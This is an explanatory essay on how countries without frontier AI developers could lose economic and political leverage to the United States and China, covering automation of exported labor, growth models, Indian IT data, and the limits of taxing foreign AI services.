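# How countries without frontier AI could lose leverage to foreign AI powers

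## What leverage do citizens and governments have, and how could it move abroad?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. In 2026, the companies that build them are in the United States and China. These two countries are the AI powers because their governments can tax and regulate the developers and decide which foreigners may use their products. All other countries, rich or poor, are lagging countries because none has a frontier developer. Lagging countries with strong economies or assets that others need, such as Japan, Germany and South Korea, are called middle powers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides countries the same way, into "producer" and "dependent" states.

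The division matters a great deal if AI takes over much of the work that people now do, rather than remaining one import among many. A lagging country would then buy from foreign firms what its own workers used to supply. Wages and the taxes on them would shrink, and the income would go instead to companies that its government may be unable to tax. Its people might still have cheaper goods and better medicine than today, but they could lose leverage over their own government, and that government could lose leverage over foreign governments and firms.

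### Leverage at home and leverage abroad

Leverage is the ability to make others take one's interests into account because one can withhold something they need or harm them. It can therefore disappear even if nothing is taken away. When an employer installs machines that can do union members' work, the union keeps its members and its right to strike, but the threat of a strike no longer worries the employer. AI could weaken leverage in the same way, by giving the stronger party a substitute for what the weaker party offers.

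Citizens have several kinds of leverage over their own government. They do the work and pay the taxes that fund the state, and they can strike or emigrate. In democracies they can vote. They also staff the army and government offices, which can't carry out orders if enough people refuse. As a last resort, they can riot. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine on AI and the social contract, gives two reasons why the powerful care about ordinary people: people bring in money through taxes or profits, and their votes or credible threats affect whether the powerful stay in power. Citizens would not lose all this leverage at once, since someone who loses her job to AI can no longer strike but can still vote.

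A government's leverage over foreign states and firms rests on a market that foreign firms want to sell to, inputs they cannot easily get elsewhere, territory for military bases or data centers, and its value as an ally. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945, as Akimitsu recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that when one country depends on a trading relationship much more than the other does, the less dependent country can turn the difference into political power.

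The AI powers also depend on other countries. Akimitsu measured the concentration of each stage of AI production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squared market shares of all suppliers. Four equal suppliers give a score of 2,500 and a monopoly gives 10,000; US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of frontier models scores only about 1,150. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, scores 4,174, advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the lithography machines that print leading-edge chips score 10,000. Some of these chokepoints, steps in a supply chain that few can perform, are in middle powers. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines, and South Korea is a major source of the memory. Akimitsu adds that such inputs are a small part of the final product's cost, so a higher price would hardly hurt the buyer. To have leverage,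 a country would have to threaten to stop supply altogether, and a small country would find it hard to make that threat credible against a much larger one.

A government does not necessarily control the chokepoints attributed to its country. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have links to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies have a link to one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. The Swiss government can put pressure on head offices and the Vietnamese government on factories, but Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection alone establishes government control.

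Leverage at home and leverage abroad also depend on each other. Foreign firms value a country's market because its people have money to spend, and its government can fund an army or subsidize a chip plant because it can tax them. If citizens stop mattering economically, their government loses some of its leverage abroad.

### Kai-Fu Lee's scenario

Kai-Fu Lee's June 2017 *New York Times* essay, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, described how this could happen. Lee headed Sinovation Ventures, a Chinese venture capital firm.

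In Lee's scenario, AI replaces bank tellers, telemarketers, traders, paralegals and radiologists, then drivers and factory workers. Unlike earlier machines, it does not create enough new jobs to make up for those lost. The companies that build or adopt AI make enormous profits. Lee thought the remedy within one country was clear, though expensive. The government taxes those companies and pays a basic income to people in need, on condition that they train for work or do community service. Tax rates have to be high because the state is supporting most of its people just as it loses the income tax they used to pay.

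The remedy works only in countries that receive the profits, and Lee expected most of the profits to go to the United States and China. A better AI product attracts more users, whose data improve the product further and attract talent. Those two countries already had the talent, market share and data to start this cycle. Other governments would have the displaced workers without the profits, and in much of the developing world a growing population would add to the unemployed. Lee could see only one alternative to poverty, which was for each of these countries to become an economic dependent of whichever AI power supplied most of its software. The country would negotiate to receive welfare subsidies in exchange for letting the "parent" nation's AI companies keep profiting from its users.

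Lee's one-paragraph account of this bargain is the weakest part of the story. The dependent government has only its market to offer, yet by this point most of its people are living on the subsidy. When they spend it on the parent's AI services, the parent's companies earn back money that the parent's taxpayers sent. The parent profits only if the dependent country has other income to spend or something else of value. In 2017, users' data could count as valuable. Without that data, the parent is paying for political influence, for stability, or out of charity, and the dependent government has very little to threaten it with.

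### What still stands from 2017

Lee was writing about narrow AI, software that learns from a lot of data in one field, such as loan repayment histories, to make one kind of decision. He thought there was no known path to general AI and that it might be hundreds of years away. He also thought machines were poorly suited to creativity, planning, work that spans several fields, and jobs that need a human touch.

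Much of that no longer holds. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Lynch (2026) summarizes in *Inside the AI Index*, found leading models at or above human level on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. On one test of real-world tasks, the success rate of AI agents rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% by the following April. Employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has dropped by nearly 20% since 2024. The timing does not prove that AI caused the drop, but software development was not among the jobs Lee expected to disappear. Correcting his mistake strengthens his argument, since a more general AI displaces more kinds of work and leaves displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into.

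Lee also overestimated the importance of data. The scarce inputs today are capital and compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models). Anton Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) describes several simultaneous loops: capable models help make more capable ones, revenue buys more compute, and users still generate data that attracts more users. But Lee's prediction that two countries would dominate has held up.

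The table below gives four measures of that dominance. The model count comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a hand-picked list of important models and credits a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips ended up. The venture capital shares are from the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026).

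| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and UK 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion (83%) | $12.4 billion (4%) | about $46 billion (13%) | Lynch |
| Venture capital going to AI firms, 2025 | 75% | 5% | EU 6%, UK 5%, others the rest | OECD |

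The United States has by far the most money and hardware for AI, with China a distant second. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The investment figures understate China's effort because they leave out the state funds its government uses to support industry. Chinese models have also been much closer to American ones in quality than in revenue.

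Ownership of AI compute is at least as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Some countries have almost no compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 30 countries hosted public cloud regions with GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. They called the places without any a "Compute Desert".

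All this is compatible with Akimitsu's low score for frontier models, about 1,150, which measures how use is spread across a dozen or so companies. That spread protects a customer against any one company, but far less against a government with authority over many of them at once.

Two more of Lee's premises need amending. He assumed that each dependent country would rely on a single AI power, with American companies winning the developed markets and Chinese companies most of the developing ones. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American chips and cloud services now help Chinese models spread. A country may therefore depend on Washington for hardware and on Beijing for software, which gives it some room to play one against the other but also exposes it to both. Several Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware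 can download and run them, and the developer does not automatically profit from each user as Lee assumed.

The other premise is that there will be large profits to tax, since Lee had in mind "ultra-profitable" AI companies. By mid-2026, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion in venture capital and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). Both companies are based in San Francisco. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe the frontier developers as commercially fragile, with borrowing far ahead of earnings. Capital, hardware and revenue have concentrated where Lee said they would, but large taxable profits for the developers themselves are still a forecast.

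### A rent that arises abroad

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare a country with labor-replacing AI to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from sources other than its own people, such as oil. A government that taxes a varied economy gains when its citizens become more productive, so it has reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. A government that lives on oil has less reason to, because it needs only to get the oil to port. They think AI would weaken that reason further, because it does not run out and could replace even the soldiers and officials an oil state still needs. They do not treat neglect as certain. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its people have done very well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies, had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014.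 Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea cut infant deaths only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt can push autocrats to share wealth, as research on Oman and the Gulf monarchies suggests, but they doubt that revolt will frighten a state with AI surveillance and cheap drones.

The analogy with oil-rich rentier states fits an AI power better than a lagging country. A rentier state has oil in its own territory, so its government can collect the rent, which is the income from controlling a scarce resource. In a lagging country, the rent from AI would go to foreign companies, which foreign governments could tax. The lagging country's government could lose the taxes its workers used to pay without gaining an income that lets it do without those workers.

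The outcome depends on whether foreign money arrives. If none does, the government still needs what its people can produce, so it still has a reason to educate and employ them, but less money to do so. If money does arrive, as a subsidy of the kind Lee described or as payment for land and minerals, the government may begin to behave like an oil state, except that foreigners control its income. Studies of oil revenue and foreign aid give some idea of how governments with such income treat their citizens.

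Some of the rent would reach other countries through share ownership. According to the OECD, American firms received about 75% of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, while American investors supplied about 56%, so foreigners evidently own part of American AI. British investors supplied 9% and EU investors 7%, and their governments can tax the gains. This helps countries that already have savings to invest, but not poor countries whose main asset was cheap labor.

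### Protections that stop at the border

Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes on AI policy, thinks AI is less likely to push most Americans into a "permanent underclass" than many people in San Francisco fear. Americans elect a government that could tax or expropriate the AI companies, restrict automation or even stop AI development, so the companies have good reason to make concessions to avoid this. AI revenue would also enlarge the American tax base, which pays for redistribution. American workers would look for new jobs within one large economy with few internal barriers. Their government would also have the final say over whom the developers serve when capacity is short.

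Leicht observes that these protections are "distinctly domestic in scope". He counts 193 countries with no frontier developer to tax or regulate. Voters in Portugal or Kenya can replace their own government, but they cannot vote for a tax on an American company's worldwide profits or for slower automation in California. They are still affected because a foreign competitor with better AI can undersell a local exporter, and a criminal abroad can use AI to attack a local bank. Foreign voters also had no say in the June 2026 US licensing order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide.

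Leicht assumes that AI progress continues, that American developers take most of the gains, and that this radically transforms the economy. Under those assumptions, he predicts that people on his "periphery" will live well by today's standards but fall further and further behind, with no influence over the countries that pull ahead. He describes the political side more starkly in an interview that Reed (2026) summarizes, saying that a country without economic leverage could do very little if the dominant power wanted its land, a military base or a resource.

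The divide between AI powers and lagging countries is less sharp than this suggests. Of the two AI powers, only the United States has free elections to protect its citizens, and Drago and Laine expect autocracies with labor-replacing AI to neglect their people. Their reasoning applies to the United States too, because a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would need its workers less, though they could still vote. Lagging countries keep some leverage over foreign companies because they set the rules for what those companies may sell on their territory. Some also have bases, chip inputs or data-center sites, which Leicht lists as bargaining assets. He recommends that middle powers trade such assets for access to frontier AI instead of attempting self-sufficiency. But a government that gets access by leasing out land and electricity doesn't depend on its citizens' work for it,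 so they will benefit only if they can still make the government share the gains.

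## How could workers in lagging countries lose their place in the world economy?

Many of the countries that have escaped poverty since the 1960s did so by selling their people's work to foreigners. They relied on labor arbitrage, the practice of moving work to wherever people will do it for less. Cheng (2025), in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, gives the example of a garment worker who earns $3 a day and competes with an American who earns $150. Shipping costs and uneven quality offset some of that 50-to-1 difference, but far from all of it.

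South Korea is the usual success story. In 1953 it had a GDP per person of $67, little infrastructure and almost no natural resources. Park Chung-hee's government later bet on exports, starting with the simplest products. Korea sold textiles in the 1960s, then moved into heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. By 2020 its GDP per person was $33,000. This nearly 500-fold rise was partly inflation, but the real increase was still large.

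Besides cheap labor, Korea had strong economic institutions and American support. But low wages got its first factories into the world market, and the profits from each stage helped pay for the next. Workers learned skills such as quality control on the job and took them along when they changed employers or started their own companies. Korea could import spinning machines and steel mills and train people to use them instead of having to invent them, which is why catch-up growth can be much faster than growth in countries that already use the best technology.

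Even before modern AI, countries that started industrializing later found manufacturing harder to enter. Several turned to services they could sell over the phone or the internet. India and the Philippines did this on a large scale, and Kenya is launching a policy meant to attract a million outsourcing jobs in five years. According to Cheng, such remote work pays two to four times as much as manufacturing.

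### How AI could cancel a wage advantage

Low wages help an exporter only if wages are a large part of the cost. Suppose labor makes up half the cost of a shirt from an American factory. An equally efficient factory that pays one-fiftieth of the American wage can make the shirt for about half as much. If machines reduce labor to 5% of the cost, the same wage difference saves less than 5%, and shipping may cost more than that.

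Cheng thinks AI will push manufacturing in this direction by making more tasks easy to automate. Garment factories are beginning to need AI-powered cutting and inventory systems to stay competitive, and a newcomer with cheap workers but little capital may be unable to afford them. Some experts he cites predict that Bangladesh could lose up to 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years. He concedes that it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing.

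Services are more exposed. Indians and Filipinos could sell programming and customer support abroad because delivering them across borders costs almost nothing, but the same is true of AI agents. A call center in Manila that used to compete with American wages increasingly competes with the price of an AI agent, which is roughly the same everywhere and keeps falling faster than any workforce can cut its wages. According to the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the price of output at the level of the first ChatGPT fell by more than 99% between 2022 and 2024.

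AI could also turn work that nobody used to trade into an import. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, describes an accounting firm that hands work to a foreign AI agent. Its customers are still local, but part of what they pay now goes abroad. The country has to pay for those agents with what it earns from exports. If trade balances, Levy Yeyati's model gives

national income = (1 − x) × T ÷ (a + b × n)

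where T is the output of goods and services that the country can trade, a is the share of spending that goes to them, and b is the share that goes to local services that agents could perform. The letters x and n stand for the fractions of revenue that traders and local service firms pay to foreign AI suppliers.

Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.4. If nobody uses foreign agents, $100 of tradable output supports an income of about $333. If local service firms start sending a quarter of their revenue abroad and tradable output stays the same, that $100 supports an income of only $250. Each dollar of income buys more, though, because the agents make local services cheaper.

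The effect of AI on a lagging country depends heavily on who keeps the saving from replacing workers. Levy Yeyati models an economy where wages have already fallen to the lowest level people will accept, so displaced workers get fewer paid hours. Using Brazil's accounts as a reference, he finds that more AI in local services reduces real output if foreign suppliers keep more than about 15% of the saving, even if the agents cost them next to nothing to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66%, because lower costs let them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for the agents. He has no data on what share suppliers actually keep, so the model does not predict whether a country will lose. Competition from open-weight models should hold the suppliers' share down.

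### Why catch-up growth could end

Poor countries can catch up because they have many workers and little capital. The first tractor on a farm adds more output than the tenth, so investors can earn good returns by equipping workers who lack machines, and wages rise as the machines arrive.

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows how automation could hurt workers in developing countries. In its basic model, a developing country owns nothing but labor, which it sells to the rest of the world as simple goods. World output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is labor. Capital receives the share α of world income and labor receives the rest. Automation raises α, which pushes wages up by increasing output but pushes them down by reducing labor's share of it.

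Labor's smaller share of output lowers wages, despite the growth in output, unless capital is very abundant. If capital's share of income, α, starts at one third, wages fall unless the world has about 4.5 times as much capital per worker as it takes to make automation worthwhile. Suppose it has twice as much, and automation raises α from one third to 0.4. World output then rises by nearly 5%, but wages fall by nearly 6%, and so does the income of a country that owns only labor. As in Lee's scenario, the winners who could compensate its workers live abroad.

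This loss may be temporary. Once capital is more productive, its owners accumulate more of it, and as long as machines need workers, the extra machines push wages back up. With only capital and labor in the model, workers end up better off than before. Korinek and Stiglitz find that this recovery can fail if land or other natural resources are so scarce that their owners take the gains, or if capital becomes a perfect substitute for labor. In the second case, a worker can earn no more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that the convergence of living standards over the past half century could then stop or even reverse.

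In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel (2025) assume that machines can perfectly substitute for workers. Another machine would then be as useful in Germany as in Ghana, and Ghana's underemployed people would no longer give anyone a reason to invest there. Nearly all income would come from owning capital. If people everywhere saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, capital would grow at the same rate everywhere. Trammell and Patel conclude that, to a first approximation, relative incomes per person would stay proportional to initial capital per person, so a country that started with ten times as much capital per person as another would stay ten times as rich.

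Ghanaians with some savings could still become much richer. But to catch up with Germans, they would have to save more or invest better than Germans do. Trammell and Patel expect the reverse, because the rich tend to save more and can invest in private companies that small investors can't. A foreign-owned robot factory in Ghana would not help much, since its profits would go abroad, except for what Ghana managed to tax.

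Natural resources would probably not make up for lagging countries' losses, even though an automated economy would still need energy, minerals and land. American companies are already building data centers in the Gulf because of its oil. But Trammell and Patel cite an estimate by Eden and Kuruc that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, with few signs of an increase. Even if low- and middle-income countries owned all of the world's natural resources, they would have to share that 5% among 6.8 billion people, by the World Bank's count, or more than four fifths of humanity. Foreigners also own some of the resources within these countries, including about half of South Africa's. Korinek and Stiglitz write that AI may also help the world use less of some resources, which would hurt oil exporters in particular.

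But the 5% figure describes today's economy and might not last. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, when capital can fully replace labor, all the long-run gains from productivity growth go to natural resources, the one input nobody can make more of. Trammell and Patel accept that the resource share would presumably approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories filled the world, but they think it may stay low for a long time before then. Even if the share rose, the winners would be countries with a lot of land per person, and Bangladesh has little.

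### What has happened to exported services so far

India's large IT companies write and maintain software for foreign clients, and they grew by billing for the hours of engineers who cost less than Western ones. In the table, headcounts at the five largest come from Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026), revenue at four of them comes from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), and the other figures come from the World Bank.

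| Where | What was measured | Result | What it misses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, five largest IT firms | Net change in employees, April to September 2026 | +16,055, against +3,097 a year earlier | Which jobs grew or shrank; includes staff abroad | Business Standard |
| India, four large IT firms | Revenue growth on the previous quarter, July to September 2026 | HCLTech 2.3%, Infosys 1.2%, TCS 0.5%, Wipro flat | Smaller exporters and foreign companies' own offices in India | EconoTimes |
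| Philippines, call centers and other outsourcing | Number of workers | About 1.3 million | Whether the number is rising or falling | World Bank |
| South Asia, about 196,000 firms | Change in job postings after ChatGPT's release, for firms with high rather than low AI exposure | −1.6% | Layoffs and unadvertised jobs | World Bank |
| South Asia, white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace | Monthly job listings | About −20% | Layoffs and unadvertised jobs | World Bank |
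| One large freelance platform | Jobs outsourced to developing countries, 2025 | −39% | Work that moved to other channels | World Bank |

The increase of 16,055 in Indian headcount is small, at less than 2% of the more than one million people the five firms employ. It looks larger beside the year-earlier figure, which was low mainly because TCS, the largest of the five, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, expects the full-year increase to be the smallest in a decade.

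The mix of workers being hired has also changed, which the total doesn't show. Vasu's firm found that new graduates made up 60 to 65% of the net increase. According to the head of TeamLease Digital, a staffing company, layoffs exceed replacement hiring among people with 5 to 12 years of experience in routine work such as manual testing and software maintenance. Hiring for AI, cloud and security roles is growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring as a whole is down 3%. But the World Bank cites research finding that across white-collar job postings in India, not just in IT, generative AI hit entry-level workers hardest.

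Falling prices may be an earlier warning than falling headcounts. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts as Clients Demand More* (2026) describes clients demanding steep price cuts and outsourcers increasingly tying their fees to results instead of hours worked. A report covered in IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) forecasts that pricing pressure and AI will delay a recovery in demand until the financial year starting in April 2027.

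*India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS kept its operating margin at 24% and Infosys at 21% in the July to September quarter. TCS also plans to turn 1 to 1.5% of its staff into engineers who install AI for clients, according to *TCS bets on 8,900 AI deployment engineers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that sells results can earn the same revenue with fewer people, so India could keep its IT firms' profits but lose wages that its engineers now earn.

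So far, hiring has slowed for the most exposed jobs, but employment has not collapsed. Cheng wrote in December 2025 that India might lose perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs within three years, and the 2026 headcounts neither confirm nor rule that out. The World Bank also cites a study of job postings in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025, which found that ChatGPT's release strongly reduced postings in high-income countries but had no statistically significant effect elsewhere. The result for those other countries is an average, though, and most of them never had large service exports to lose. The data also end before many of the improvements in AI agents.

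A small number of jobs can matter a lot to a country. In Kenya, IT, finance and professional services contributed 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of growth. These sectors are also among the few routes into the middle class for educated young people.

Some workers move abroad for jobs, and the money they send home, called remittances, is a major source of income for India and the Philippines. This income depends on job markets in the host countries. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones, so migrants to rich countries work where AI threatens a larger share of jobs. But many of them do physical work, and a Filipino nurse or an Indian construction worker is much safer from today's AI than an Indian programmer in California, who faces the same competition as a programmer in Bangalore.

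Judging by the work migrants do, remittances should hold up longer than service exports, but immigration policy could change that. Stricter US visa rules have already led Indian IT firms to hire more people locally. If AI took office jobs in India and the United States at the same time, more Indians would want to emigrate just as Americans became less willing to let them in.

### The case for gains from adoption

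The World Bank calls AI a historic opportunity for developing countries. Its argument starts from the fact that most people there don't work in offices. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, mostly in farming, retail and hospitality. Generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and assist people in another 16.2%.

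Workers in lagging countries lack expertise because there are too few doctors, agricultural advisers and good teachers, and training more can take generations. If AI makes such skills cheap, workers there become more productive. Labor arbitrage connected poor workers with rich countries' capital and know-how by exporting what the workers made. Cheap AI would bring the know-how to them, and a farmer with a better weather forecast benefits no matter who owns the model.

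Some good evidence for this comes from individual projects. In a randomized trial in Ghana, students used Rori, a math tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. They gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. Nuru, an offline phone app, diagnosed diseased crop leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers did. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to raise their spending by as much as a third and saved others up to $560.

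An AI business adviser in Kenya helped businesses that were already doing well but made weaker ones do worse, mainly because their owners followed generic advice that didn't suit their business. AI use is also much lower in poorer countries. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. In surveys, 24% of US firms used AI agents or automated their workflows with AI, compared with an average of 10% of firms in six developing countries.

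Cheap expertise from AI can also hurt the local people who used to supply it, such as medical specialists, even if their patients benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) models AI that works autonomously and finds that its effect on workers depends on the skills a country already has. In a rich country, AI may take over routine knowledge work and move people toward harder problems, while in a poor country it may do the reverse.

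In the World Bank's most optimistic AI scenario, developing countries also catch up more slowly than they would without AI. Without AI, the Bank projects annual potential growth (the growth an economy can sustain) of 1.2% in advanced economies and 4.1% in developing ones during the 2020s. In the AI scenario, these rise to 3.6% and 4.9%, which shrinks the developing countries' lead in growth from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. The ratio of advanced economies' output to developing economies' output would then take about 55 years to halve, instead of about 25.

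These figures are based on current patterns of adoption. Poor countries could improve on those patterns, but the World Bank thinks that unlikely. In its baseline scenario, the gap in the share of people using AI between high-income countries and the rest grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035. The Bank sees a high probability that AI will increase inequality between countries.

### Full automation, or AI that still needs people

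The pessimists and the World Bank disagree mainly about whether AI will continue to depend on human labor. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that if people remained a bottleneck for some important goods and services, demand for their work would soar and labor's share of income could even rise. In that case the World Bank's argument is sound, because cheap expertise makes a farmer's work more valuable. The argument fails under full automation, because machines could then do the farming too.

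The World Bank's exposure figures measure what generative AI can do in today's jobs, and they are low for poor countries because much of the work there is manual, so they can't settle this question. The World Bank also models a scenario in which AI learns to do routine physical work. In that scenario, three quarters of occupations are exposed by 2035, as is more than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when full automation will arrive.

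AI may well master office work years before robots can farm, build or care for the sick, and so far it has advanced in that order. In a poor country, farmers and patients could then benefit while programmers and call center workers lost their customers. Most people would still have work, but more of them would be working for each other in jobs that don't bring in the foreign money the country needs to pay for AI. In Levy Yeyati's model, national income can fall under these conditions even without full automation. Citizens would keep some leverage over their government because it would still need their labor, but the country would have less to sell to the rest of the world.

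## Can a government tax AI that is owned and run abroad?

Employed workers are easy to tax. Employers withhold income tax from workers' pay, and employers and workers usually both owe payroll contributions toward pensions or health insurance. When workers spend the rest, they pay value-added tax (VAT), which sellers add to the price of most goods and services. Employers also owe corporate tax on any profit they make from the workers' labor.

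If an employer replaces a worker with an AI service from abroad, the government can still tax the employer, but it has much less power over the foreign supplier.

| Tax | A local employee does the work | A foreign AI service does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | The employer deducts it from her pay | None |
| Payroll contributions | She and her employer pay them | None |
| VAT | She pays it when she spends her wages | Households pay it on subscriptions; businesses can usually reclaim it |
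| Corporate tax | The employer pays it on its profit | The employer still pays it, but the AI supplier usually doesn't |
| Withholding tax on payments abroad | None | The buyer may have to deduct it from the payment, unless a tax treaty prevents this |

VAT is a tax on final consumption, so a business gets back the VAT it pays on its inputs. If an accounting firm buys AI agents for $100,000, the government keeps no VAT from that purchase. It collects VAT when a household buys the final product, as it did when human accountants did the work.

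### Why the supplier's profit is out of reach

Governments drew up the rules for taxing cross-border profits in the 1920s. As Human Rights Watch explains, thousands of bilateral treaties built on those rules generally let a government tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a "permanent establishment" in the country, meaning a physical presence such as an office. This was practical a century ago because a company could hardly do much business in a country without a shop, a factory or agents, and tax inspectors could visit them, read the books and seize goods if the company didn't pay. The rule also kept two countries from taxing the same profit in full.

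Internet companies no longer need premises where their customers are. Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh, more than a third of the population, and no office there. Between 2015 and 2024, six American tech giants earned nearly half of their $11 trillion in revenue abroad, but only 30% of the taxes they reported were to foreign governments, disproportionately those of tax havens. An AI developer can likewise sell the work of thousands of accountants in a country where it has no premises. Lee's remedy of taxing the AI companies' profits is therefore available mainly to the countries where those companies are based.

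Tax treaties create most of the legal obstacle, but poor countries have few of them. The International Centre for Tax and Development calculates that treaties cover 81% of service imports worldwide but only 11% in low-income countries. A country without a treaty can write its own rules. According to Regfollower, a tax news service, many developing countries withhold tax from almost all payments sent abroad.

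A tax on foreign AI is harder to enforce than to pass. Kenya, for example, has no tax treaty with the United States limiting what it can tax, but its officials can't inspect a company's books in California, and a foreign AI company may have nothing in Kenya for them to seize. They could block the service, but then Kenyan businesses would lose access to it.

### What comes back when AI replaces wages

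Suppose AI displaces workers who earned $10 million in wages, taxed at 30%. The government loses $3 million in revenue. The local firms that employed these workers now pay $4 million to a foreign AI company and keep the other $6 million as extra profit. A 25% corporate tax on that profit recovers $1.5 million. A 3% levy on the payments abroad would raise another $0.12 million, leaving the government $1.38 million short.

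Now suppose the workers were programmers in Bangalore whose clients were in London. The clients end the contract and buy AI directly. No Indian firm has a higher profit and no payment leaves India, so the Indian government loses the full 3. It also loses the corporate tax on the outsourcing company's profit from the contract.

The result for other cases depends on the price of AI:

| What happens to the wages of 10 | Tax recovered | Net loss |
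|---|---|---|
| Local firms pay 4 for foreign AI and keep 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same, with a 3% levy on the 4 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Local firms pay 8 and keep 2, with the levy | 0.74 | 2.26 |
| AI is almost free and local firms keep 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Foreign clients buy the AI directly | 0 | 3 |

Even if the AI were free, this government would lose revenue, because it taxes profit at a lower rate than wages. In the first case, it would need a 37.5% levy to close the gap with a levy alone, if the AI company absorbed the cost. If the company added the levy to its price, local profits and the tax on them would fall, and the levy would have to be 50%.

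The example leaves out what the displaced workers do next, which could matter more than any levy. If they found new jobs at half their old pay, the tax on their new wages would bring in 1.5. Together with the corporate tax, that would fully restore the government's revenue in the first case, while in the Bangalore case it would restore half.

It also leaves out VAT. The workers took home 7, and if they spent all of it in the country, a 20% VAT would have brought in about 1.17. If the firms' owners spend their after-tax profit of 4.5 in the same way, VAT brings in 0.75, so the government loses roughly another 0.4. It loses more if the owners save the money or spend it abroad. Where local firms compete hard, they may have to pass the 6 on to customers as lower prices. The extra corporate tax then disappears, though the customers can spend what they save on other local goods, which gives someone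 else a taxable income.

Some displaced workers will need benefits, which will add to government spending. But payroll contributions earn workers pension rights, so a government that collects less in contributions today may owe smaller pensions later.

The 30% rate is higher than what most workers in poor countries pay, since small farmers and street vendors often pay no income tax. But call centers and software companies pay regular salaries through banks, so the workers most exposed to AI are likely to be among the few who do pay income tax. Human Rights Watch reports that 71 governments already collect less than 15% of GDP in taxes, the level the International Monetary Fund considers a tipping point for funding essential services.

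### Digital services taxes

Many governments have tried to get around the physical-presence rule with a digital services tax, which takes a few percent of what large digital companies earn from a country's users, even if the companies have no office there. The table's figures come from Enache's *Are Digital Services Taxes a Viable Solution for the EU Budget?*, written for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that wants these taxes abolished.

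| Country | Rate | What it covers | Latest annual yield | Share of government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | Online advertising | €137 million (2025) | 0.06% |
| France | 3% | Online platforms, targeted advertising, user data | €891 million (2025) | 0.06% |
| Italy | 3% | Online advertising, platforms, user data | €455 million (2024) | 0.05% |
| Spain | 3% | Online advertising, user data | €410 million (2025) | 0.07% |
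| Turkey | 7.5%, cut to 5% in 2026 | Online advertising, digital content, paid social media services | €395 million (2024) | 0.24% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | Social media, search engines, marketplaces | €1,042 million (2025) | 0.10% |

Kenya's experience is more typical of lagging countries. Its 1.5% tax on foreign digital companies, introduced in 2021, raised only $5 million in 2024. In December 2024, Kenya replaced it with an effective 3% levy on foreign providers' digital revenue. According to Human Rights Watch, the two taxes together raised $12 million in a recent fiscal year, or about 20 cents per Kenyan.

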